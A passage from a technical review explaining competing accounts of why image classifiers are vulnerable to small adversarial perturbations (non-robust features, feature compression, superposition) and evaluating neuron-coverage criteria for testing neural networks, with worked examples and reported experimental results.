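Their tests of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights, suggest that the two weaknesses are separate. The method cut the share of inputs scoring below 0.1 at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L-infinity change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3 brightness steps. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051, or 13 steps.

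Gabriel Goh raised a different problem in 2019. When target classes are chosen at random, a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Goh found that this leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy. It cannot easily explain the next-class result, because relying on robust features there would lead to the wrong answer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how useful non-robust features are in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. The non-robust features were of little use there, while robust features and natural pictures carried over well. They therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their finding limits Ilyas and colleagues' claim that these features are useful but does not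 refute it, since Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness by the label and tested ordinary classifiers.

The same paper found that networks trained without labels on robust features were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues found a similar failure when training with labels. Their network trained on the robust image set had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

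Crawford and colleagues concluded that this failure occurred because the network had learned non-robust features again, rather than because robust features are not enough for robustness. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1 on their measure, so few were bugs. When they used this network's activations to build another picture set, the pictures resembled those built from an ordinary network. They think a training set doesn't determine which features a network will use, because the same robust feature can be assembled from many non-robust ones.

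### When a network keeps only some informative directions

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to the network instead of the data. They compare a network with the classifier that tolerates the largest perturbations, which in their examples assigns each input to the nearest known data point.

A case with two input values shows the difference. Each data point is x = Az, where z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1, the label is z₂, and

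A = [ 6  3 ]
  [ 0  1 ]

The four points are (9, 1) and (−3, 1) with label +1, and (3, −1) and (−9, −1) with label −1. A linear network that outputs z₂ exactly must use the last row of the inverse of A, which is (0, 1), so its output depends only on the second value. Every point is 1 away from the network's decision boundary, so changing (9, 1) to (9, −0.01) changes the predicted label.

The first value also determines the label, since −9, −3, 3 and 9 correspond to labels −1, +1, −1 and +1, respectively. The nearest-point classifier uses both values. Each point is √40, or 6.32, from the closest point with the other label, so this classifier tolerates changes of up to half that distance, or 3.16. The network tolerates changes of up to 1, which is 32% of 3.16. This ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the direction the network uses, (0, 1), and the direction that separates the labels,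 (3, 1).

Gao and colleagues extend the calculation to d dimensions by filling A with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The label is the last of d signs, so changing it while keeping the others moves the point along the last column of A, which has a length of about √d. The network's output must not depend on the other d − 1 signs, so its weights must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 columns, which leaves only one direction. The last column's component in that direction is a single draw from the same distribution, typically around 1 in size whatever the value of d. The change needed to alter the network's prediction therefore stays about the same size as d increases, while the change needed to alter the nearest-point classifier's prediction grows like √d. Their ratio is roughly 1/√d, or about 1/55 for 3,072 values.

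Part of this gap arises because linear networks can only have straight boundaries. In the two-value case, no straight boundary is more than a distance of 1 from all four points, whereas the nearest-point classifier's boundary is bent. For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues prove only a local version of the result, and they derive the dependence on d by treating the gradients as random directions.

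Their general argument is based on how the gap between two logits changes along two paths. On the straight line from a picture to the nearest picture of another class, the gap changes per unit of distance by the length of its gradient times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient changes the gap by the gradient's full length per unit of distance. If that length stays roughly constant, the attacker's path is about cos θ times as long as the straight line.

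The predictions fit small networks well. In 18 linear networks with 12 inputs, the cosine averaged 0.36, compared with a predicted 0.33. In a non-linear network with 17 inputs, the shortest successful attacks on two groups of inputs were 0.155 and 0.146 of the relevant distance, and the corresponding cosines were 0.153 and 0.150.

There is less evidence from real pictures. Gao and colleagues erased part of the stroke in five handwritten 7s until each looked like a 1, and took half the distance between the two versions as the best attainable tolerance. The successful attacks were 25% to 82% of that length. A prediction based on the gradients along the whole path was close for four of the five digits.

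For four ImageNet photographs of English springers, they estimated the best attainable tolerance as half the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The attacks were 6% to 8% of that length, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%. The estimate is probably too high, because a closer picture of a hound could exist outside the collection. The attacks were also almost the same length for all four photographs, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that their length depended more on the attack's settings than on the photographs.

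Gao and colleagues argue that a feature that looks non-robust may be a compressed part of a robust one, and that a robust classifier may need it. In the two-value case, the second value is part of the robust direction (3, 1). But deleting it would lower the best attainable tolerance only from 3.16 to 3 and would force a classifier to use the first value, which is more robust. The example therefore supports the claim that the second value is part of a robust feature, but gives little reason to keep it.

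### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a way for a layer to store more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's activations, and the directions overlap because there isn't room for all of them to be perpendicular. Write aᵢ for how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ for its direction, a vector of length 1. The layer's activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and the network reads feature j by projecting them onto vⱼ:

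read-out of feature j = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from other features. Most features are absent from any given picture, so the interference is normally small.

Take three features in two dimensions:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (0.5, −0.866)

The overlaps are v₁ · v₂ = v₁ · v₃ = 0.5 and v₂ · v₃ = −0.5. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 0.4, the read-out of feature 1 is 0.2. A network can suppress this false signal by subtracting 0.3 from each read-out and replacing negative results with zero.

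If an attacker activates features 2 and 3 at 0.4 each, the read-out of feature 1 is 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is above the threshold even though feature 1 is absent. The read-outs of features 2 and 3 are only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 each, below the threshold, so the network suppresses both. The activations are (0.4, 0), the same as feature 1 alone would produce at strength 0.4, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. When hundreds of features overlap, each one needs only a tiny activation to produce the same effect.

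### Experiments on superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this mechanism in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data leads such a network to store more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the data used to measure vulnerability, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend.

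Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension for the same kind of data. In one comparison, the average interference between different features was about twice as large in an ordinary toy network as in an adversarially trained one. Many of the adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how much they overlap.

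For real pictures, Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 attacks of several sizes. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they could not measure superposition directly. Instead they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features in a long learned list. It rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But adversarial training might also make the activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

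*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses a classification task whose correct answer can always be computed. Each class has its own group of input values, and the class with the largest sum is correct. The researchers can therefore check whether any perturbation has changed the true class. A linear network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and then scores k classes.

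When m equaled k, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial inputs. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. When the researchers kept one class perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. These interventions show that superposition can cause adversarial inputs in this task.

Stevinson and colleagues also derived that the best perturbation for changing a prediction from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W compresses the inputs and the vectors w score the classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network this expression is the gradient that PGD follows, whether or not the class directions overlap.

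Their transfer experiment, which is more informative, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and varied how strongly the classes' inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, the two networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks on one network also worked on the other. When classes occurred together in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the data fixed the order of all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

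The experiments on photographs used vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. They tested how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the CIFAR-10 correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

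Changing a layer's width is an intervention, but these correlations describe the side effects of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. The transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes still had adversarial inputs, although overlaps between class directions explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Neither paper has isolated the effect of superposition on the robust accuracy of an ordinary image classifier.

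### Where the accounts agree and differ

All three accounts explain why perturbations look like noise, since the network responds to combinations of pixels that mean nothing to a person. The accounts based on non-robust features and superposition also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar features or arrange them in similar ways.

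The two explanations could describe parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop all the weak features and no strong ones at all four levels of feature rarity, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels. A network that stores fewer features has less superposition.

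However, the set-up makes this outcome likely. The weak features had one thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude, so leaving out a weak feature adds about 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one. Elimadi also notes that the task is reconstruction, which is much simpler than classifying real pictures.

The accounts differ on what would make a network robust. The table lists what each one implies for three changes to an ordinary classifier.

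| Change | Non-robust features | Feature compression | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove easily altered patterns from the pictures | More robust | More robust only if the network then uses more of the informative directions | More robust only if the remaining features overlap less |
| Give each learned feature its own direction, with the same pictures and features | No change | No change unless the gradient turns towards the nearest picture of another class | More robust |
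| Make the network use more of the informative directions | No change if it still relies on easily altered patterns | More robust | Possibly less robust, if it has to store more features in the same space |

The experiment with robust pictures made the first of these changes, and the new network was partially robust. This result cannot settle the question, because the network may have learned non-robust features again and may also have stored fewer features.

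Changing how much the feature directions overlap would better distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train two classifiers on the same pictures, with the same features and clean accuracy, but with overlapping feature directions in one and perpendicular directions in the other. They would then attack both with AutoAttack and measure the angle between each network's gradient and the direction to the nearest picture of another class. If the perpendicular network had higher robust accuracy but the same angle, superposition would be the best explanation. If its robust accuracy were higher only when its angle was smaller, feature compression would also fit. If both networks had the same robust accuracy, the easily altered patterns themselves would be the likelier cause.

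The decisive comparison is between networks that learn the same features but differ in how much the features' directions overlap. Researchers can already make this comparison in toy networks, where they choose the features. In image classifiers, widening a layer makes room for perpendicular directions, but the network may use that room to learn more features. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in image classifiers, so the comparison still needs a method that works there.

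## Test criteria that count activated neurons

Even a developer who knows why small perturbations change labels still has to test a particular network to decide whether it is ready for use. A large set of test images can leave much of the network's behaviour untested. Coverage criteria are meant to reveal these gaps, and researchers have proposed many of them for neural networks since 2017.

### Why code coverage fails for a network

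Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of each if-condition, that the tests take. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. Random tests would almost certainly miss that number, but branch coverage would show that one branch had never run. Some safety standards set targets for these scores. For example, the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels.

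The program that runs a network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. It executes the same lines for ordinary and adversarial images, and the learned weights determine the answer. Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. Each set of ten caused every line of code to run but strongly activated at most 34% of the neurons. In three ImageNet networks, the inputs strongly activated only 0.3% to 1.5% of the neurons.

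This comparison shows that code coverage is useless here. It is weaker evidence for counting neurons instead, because any other measure that stayed far below 100% on ten pictures would have done just as well in the comparison.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as the network's counterpart to statement coverage. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and t a threshold, the score is

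NC(T) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but its text makes clear that one input is enough.) For thresholds such as 0.75, they first rescale the activations of each layer, separately for each input, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

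DeepXplore argues that each neuron tends to learn its own rule, so activating more neurons tests more rules. In a digit network with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while pictures of different digits shared about 46, so activation does depend on what a picture shows. But Szegedy and colleagues' earlier result on random mixtures of neurons casts doubt on the idea that each neuron learns its own rule.

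### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected to using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have a high average activation that varies little, while others have a low average that varies a lot, so one neuron may easily exceed a threshold that another cannot reach. The rescaling adds another problem, because an activation of 0.3 then means something different for each picture.

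Their criteria use the lowest and highest activations, low_n and high_n, that the training pictures produce in each neuron n. Activations between these limits belong to the neuron's main region. Those below low_n belong to one corner region, and those above high_n belong to the other.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each main region into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test input reaches:

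KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

**Neuron boundary coverage** counts corner regions. Let U be the number of neurons that some test input pushes above high_n, and L the number that some test input pushes below low_n. Then

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 · |N|)

**Strong neuron activation coverage** uses only the upper corners:

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input. A related score counts the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers, which Ma and colleagues call patterns.

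### A worked example

Take one layer with four neurons and a test set of three inputs.

| Neuron | Training range | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| B | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 to 8 | 3 | 5 | 9.5 |

- Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0: A, C and D exceed 0 at least once and B never does, so the score is 3/4, or 75%.
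- k-multisection coverage with k = 4: A reaches its first and fourth sections, B only its first, C its first and second, and D its second and third. That makes 7 sections out of 16, or about 44%.
- Neuron boundary coverage: input 3 pushes A and D above their ranges, and input 2 pushes C below its range. That makes 3 corner regions out of 8, or 37.5%.
- Strong activation coverage: A and D exceed their upper limits, so the score is 2/4, or 50%.
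- Top-k coverage: D is the most active neuron for all three inputs, so the top-1 score is 25%. With k = 2, A and C also appear, and the score is 75%.

Raising the threshold for neuron coverage to 4 lowers the score to 50%. Neuron B would then have to reach twice its training maximum to count as activated. Ma and colleagues objected to this kind of mismatch.

These settings matter just as much in real networks. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the neuron coverage of the standard CIFAR-10 test set on the ResNet20 network. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75. At a threshold of 0, coverage cannot increase, so it cannot help a developer choose further tests, even though the network mislabels 31% of these pictures.

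### Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers

Developers of critical aviation software use a stricter rule than branch coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false outcome that depends on several conditions, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the rule with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4".

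| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across tests 1 and 2, every condition and the decision take both truth values, but all three conditions change at once. Comparing tests 2 and 3 isolates the effect of a, comparing tests 3 and 4 isolates that of b, and comparing tests 1 and 4 isolates that of c.

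Sun and colleagues carry this over to networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. The sign of a neuron is positive if its value before the function max(0, x) is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons (i, j) under the sign-sign criterion if

- neuron i changes sign between the two inputs,
- no other neuron in i's layer changes sign, and
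- neuron j in the next layer changes sign.

The score is the fraction of pairs that are covered. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value that the tester considers large, such as a doubling.

| Criterion | Change in the earlier layer | Change in neuron j |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only neuron i changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | No neuron changes sign, but i's value changes a lot | Changes sign |
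| Sign-value | Only neuron i changes sign | Keeps its sign, but its value changes a lot |
| Value-value | No neuron changes sign, but i's value changes a lot | Keeps its sign, but its value changes a lot |

The sign-sign criterion is meant to show that neuron i affects neuron j independently, but it fixes only the signs of the other neurons in i's layer, so their values can change. In the paper's own example, three neurons have the values (0.4, 0, −0.1) on one input and (−1, 2, −1) on the other, before negative values are set to zero. Only the first neuron changes sign, because 0 counts as positive. A neuron in the next layer computes 2v₁ − 7v₂ + v₃ from their activations and goes from 0.8 to −14, so the criterion counts the first neuron and this one as a covered pair. But switching off the first neuron alone would lower the sum only to 0, which is still positive under the criterion. The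 sign changed because the second neuron rose from 0 to 2.

These criteria require many more tests than neuron coverage. A network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 152 hidden neurons but 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. Full sign-sign coverage also guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that changes sign is positive for one of the two inputs.

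### Using coverage to generate tests

A coverage score can also guide a search for new tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual loop. The software alters pictures from a seed pool, uses the change in coverage to decide which pictures to alter next and how, and stops when it reaches a target score or runs out of time.

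DeepXplore, the system that Pei and colleagues built, follows the gradient instead of making blind changes. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and a seed picture to which all of them give the same label c. It picks one network j at random and one neuron n that no test has yet activated, then changes the picture step by step to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

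Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third pushes the new neuron toward activation. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. When network j's label differs from the others', DeepXplore saves the picture as a test, updates its record of activated neurons and moves to the next seed.

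DeepXplore's steps resemble those of projected gradient descent, but it restricts the kind of change rather than keeping the change small. In most of the image experiments, it could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, so that the content stayed the same. Many of its test images are therefore visibly altered and are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense. In one example, a driving network steered left on a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the scene was slightly darker.

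Pei and colleagues define a fault as a disagreement between networks. People then do not have to label each new picture, because at least one of the networks must be wrong when they disagree. This definition misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. The evidence on transfer suggests otherwise, because separately trained networks often give an adversarial input the same wrong label.

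DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, using 2,000 seeds for each. Its tests activated about 34% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33% more than the same number of adversarial inputs. Adding 100 of its tests to the training data of digit-recognition networks improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding random or adversarial inputs.

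Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term on images of digits by setting its weight, λ₂, to 0 or 1. In three runs, adding the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and lowered the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They accept the loss because the disagreements became more diverse, and a search without the term may keep finding the same flaw. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each new picture and its own seed, which shows that the pictures had changed more but not that they exposed more kinds of error.

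### Adversarial inputs as the faults

Ma and colleagues counted adversarial inputs as faults and tested whether including them changes the scores on their criteria. They attacked three small digit-recognition networks and two ImageNet networks, then added each batch of adversarial inputs to an equally large set of clean test pictures. The table gives some of the results. JSMA concentrates its changes on relatively few pixels, and iterative FGSM takes many small steps, like projected gradient descent.

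| Network and test set | k-multisection, k = 10,000 | Neuron boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (digits), clean only | 39.7% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-4, with JSMA | 52.3% | 16.2% | 27.7% |
| LeNet-4, with Carlini–Wagner | 50.1% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), clean only | 22.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50, with iterative FGSM | 29.6% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50, with Carlini–Wagner | 29.4% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

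Neuron coverage, by contrast, hardly changed at any of four thresholds. Ma and colleagues concluded that their finer criteria capture a difference between clean and adversarial inputs that neuron coverage misses, and that higher scores may mean a better chance of finding defects. They cautioned, however, that raising coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Each combined set is twice as large as the clean set, and these scores cannot fall when a set grows. The experiment needed a control in which the added pictures were clean.

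For strong activation coverage, a simple calculation can replace that control. If the 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits are alike, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to come from any of the 70,000, so it comes from a test digit one time in seven. The expected score is therefore 14.3%, close to the 13.5% and 14.9% measured for the two larger digit networks. The smallest network, with only 52 neurons, scored 38.5%. Another 10,000 clean digits would raise the expected score to 20,000 out of 80,000, or 25%. Only one of the eight adversarial batches for the two larger networks raised the score above 25%.

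The effect is more convincing on ImageNet. Iterative FGSM raised ResNet-50's coverage from 4.7% to 13.1%, while doubling the number of clean pictures could be expected to double it at most. The Carlini–Wagner attack raised coverage only to 5.4%, so some adversarial inputs push many neurons outside their training range and others push very few.

The pattern score is even more sensitive to the number of pictures. In ResNet-50, 5,000 clean pictures produced 4,999 different patterns, and adding 5,000 pictures made with iterative FGSM brought the total to 9,998. Nearly every picture has its own pattern, whether or not the network labels it correctly. A later study of language models, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), did include a control. It found that inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless noisy ones.

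Sun and colleagues also treated adversarial inputs as faults. A test pair fails if its two inputs lie within a set distance of each other but receive different labels. On ten networks that classify digits, their software reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial. They regard a network with high coverage and few adversarial pairs as robust.

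Sun and colleagues' search method makes these percentages hard to interpret. For small networks, it fixes which neurons are on or off, which makes the network linear, and then solves for the smallest L-infinity change that produces the required signs. For large networks, it starts from an FGSM step. Both procedures look for inputs close to a clean picture, much as an attack does, so they should be expected to find some adversarial inputs. Sun and colleagues did not test whether covering neuron pairs finds more adversarial inputs than an ordinary attack with the same computing time.

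### The shared assumption and what counting leaves out

All these criteria assume that tests are more likely to reveal errors if they exercise more of a network's internal states. In ordinary software, the reason for this assumption is that a test can't reveal errors in code it doesn't run. But Usman and colleagues point out that every test of a network exercises almost every neuron, and behaviour differs because the activations have different values.

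Many errors may also depend on combinations of activations. Pei and colleagues motivate their criterion with an imaginary network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a clown. Neuron coverage would not require that test, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover the two neurons separately. In the worked example, a fourth input with activations of 0.5, 0, 2.5 and 9.5 would combine values from inputs 1 and 3 in a new way without raising any of the five scores.

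The counts also don't measure how far an activation lies outside its usual range. If input 3 gave neuron D an activation of 950 instead of 9.5, every score in the example would stay the same.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a criterion called NLC, which keeps that information by using the variances and covariances of activations instead of counting. Its score can fall as tests are added. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Updating the score only when it rises prevents this but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when to stop adding tests. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion should never fall as tests are added, should not depend on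 their order and should have a known upper limit. Counting covered sections or neurons meets all three conditions.

A count also describes a whole test set, so it gives little information about any one input. A second copy of input 3 would add nothing to the scores, though it lies as far outside the training ranges as the first. A detector has to evaluate each input separately, so it needs a measure such as surprise adequacy, which compares one input's activations with those of the training data.

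## Whether higher coverage exposes more failures

A coverage score helps a tester choose between test sets of the same size only if sets with higher scores expose more failures. DeepGauge's experiment could not show whether they do, because each set with adversarial inputs was twice as large as the clean set. Researchers have since compared sets of equal size, and have also deliberately raised coverage and counted the failures. In most of these experiments, higher coverage did not reliably expose more failures.

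### What makes the scores rise

In 2018, researchers measured how adversarial inputs change coverage under four criteria in a CIFAR-10 network with 2,208 neurons. They added 1,000 adversarial inputs to the 10,000 clean test pictures, using one attack at a time. BIM is another name for iterative FGSM. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps. The table shows the coverage in per cent after each addition.

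| Criterion | Clean | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 26.15 | 26.28 | 26.28 | 26.28 | 26.33 | 27.01 |
| k-multisection | 28.77 | 29.30 | 29.51 | 34.09 | 34.31 | 34.41 |
| Neuron boundary | 6.56 | 7.26 | 7.30 | 23.96 | 24.01 | 24.84 |
| Strong activation | 12.58 | 13.71 | 13.80 | 47.11 | 47.20 | 47.70 |

Neuron coverage rose by less than one percentage point, or about 19 neurons. Strong activation coverage almost quadrupled, rising by 35 percentage points, but 33 of those points came from BIM-B alone. BIM-A inputs also fool the network but added only 0.09 points. The two attacks differ mainly in how far they continue after the label has changed, so strong activation coverage seems to reflect extreme activations rather than errors.

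The inputs from FGSM and BIM-A may even have raised coverage less than the same number of clean pictures would have. The earlier estimate for the digit networks used the test pictures' share of all pictures. Here, 2,000 more clean pictures would raise that share from 10,000 out of 60,000 to 12,000 out of 62,000. Increasing the measured 12.58% by the same proportion predicts a rise of about 2 percentage points, but the two attacks produced a rise of only 1.2.

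In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) applied Carlini–Wagner perturbations to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures without changing the label that a ResNet-50 gave them. These harmless perturbations raised neuron boundary coverage by 3.33 points. Successful Carlini–Wagner inputs, which did change the label and were made from the 50,000 training pictures, raised it by 3.94 points. With PGD, the harmless perturbations added nothing and the successful ones added 13.83 points. The exact figures call for some caution because the 10,000 clean test pictures also scored 0%, but the calculation above predicts about 17%.

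### Adversarial inputs in every cell

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suggested why coverage and failures might be only weakly related. The finer criteria divide the space of activations into small cells. The paper's preliminary study found adversarial inputs spread throughout these cells, while the available natural images were very sparse.

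Ten neurons with 1,000 sections each have 10³⁰ possible combinations of sections, so any collection of photographs leaves nearly all of them empty. If an attack can find an adversarial input from almost any starting point, the attack exposes the failure whether or not it reaches a new combination. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the faults found in earlier coverage-guided tests to the search for adversarial inputs. The same objection applies to Sun and colleagues' search for covered neuron pairs.

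### Raising coverage on purpose

If coverage helps to expose failures, an attack that also raises coverage should produce better tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built such attacks by adding a term to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their version of the latter minimises

c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ_l D( out_l(x + δ), U )

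Here L falls as the attack gets closer to changing the label. D measures how far the activations of layer l are from U, where all activations are equal. A larger λ puts more weight on evening out the activations, which activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive.

The researchers attacked four digit-recognition networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two networks that steer a car. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each by varying λ, the layer and the attack settings. On average, 65% of the pictures fooled the network with λ = 0, 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000.

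Part of this drop comes from the design, since a search that must also even out the activations has fewer ways to change the label. The drop shows the effect of pursuing coverage with this method, but it does not show that a set with high coverage is worse in itself.

Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Only two were strongly positive, 33 were negative, and eight had no value. Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from Carlini–Wagner attacks on a digit network with ten hidden layers. A similar network with five hidden layers had correlations of −0.23 and −0.18 at the same thresholds, so a tester could not have known in advance whether higher coverage would accompany higher or lower attack success.

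Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural, with two standard measures of realism getting worse in 44 of 64 comparisons. In 21 of 64 comparisons, the network's answers also became concentrated on fewer classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. DeepXplore had likewise found fewer disagreements when it used its coverage term.

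### Test sets of equal size

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, ran the control that DeepGauge's experiment lacked. In a ResNet-20, 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner inputs raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more clean images instead raised it to 64.50%.

Their main study covered nine combinations of network and dataset, including two ImageNet networks. For each network, attack and set size, they drew 500 test sets in which the share of adversarial inputs varied at random from 0% to 100%. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and that share, which is 1 if both rank the test sets in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives some results for sets of 1,000 images.

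| Criterion | CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, FGSM | CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, Carlini–Wagner | ImageNet ResNet-50, FGSM | ImageNet ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Top-k | 0.07 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.71 |
| k-multisection | −0.33 | −0.49 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| Strong activation | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

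Strong activation coverage did best overall, with a correlation above 0.4 in five of the 29 combinations of network and attack. The correlation for k-multisection coverage exceeded 0.4 in only one combination and was negative in 13. Chen and colleagues attribute the high values under FGSM to the size of its perturbations. FGSM does not try to keep them small, so it pushes more neurons outside their training range. This explanation matches the difference between BIM-A and BIM-B.

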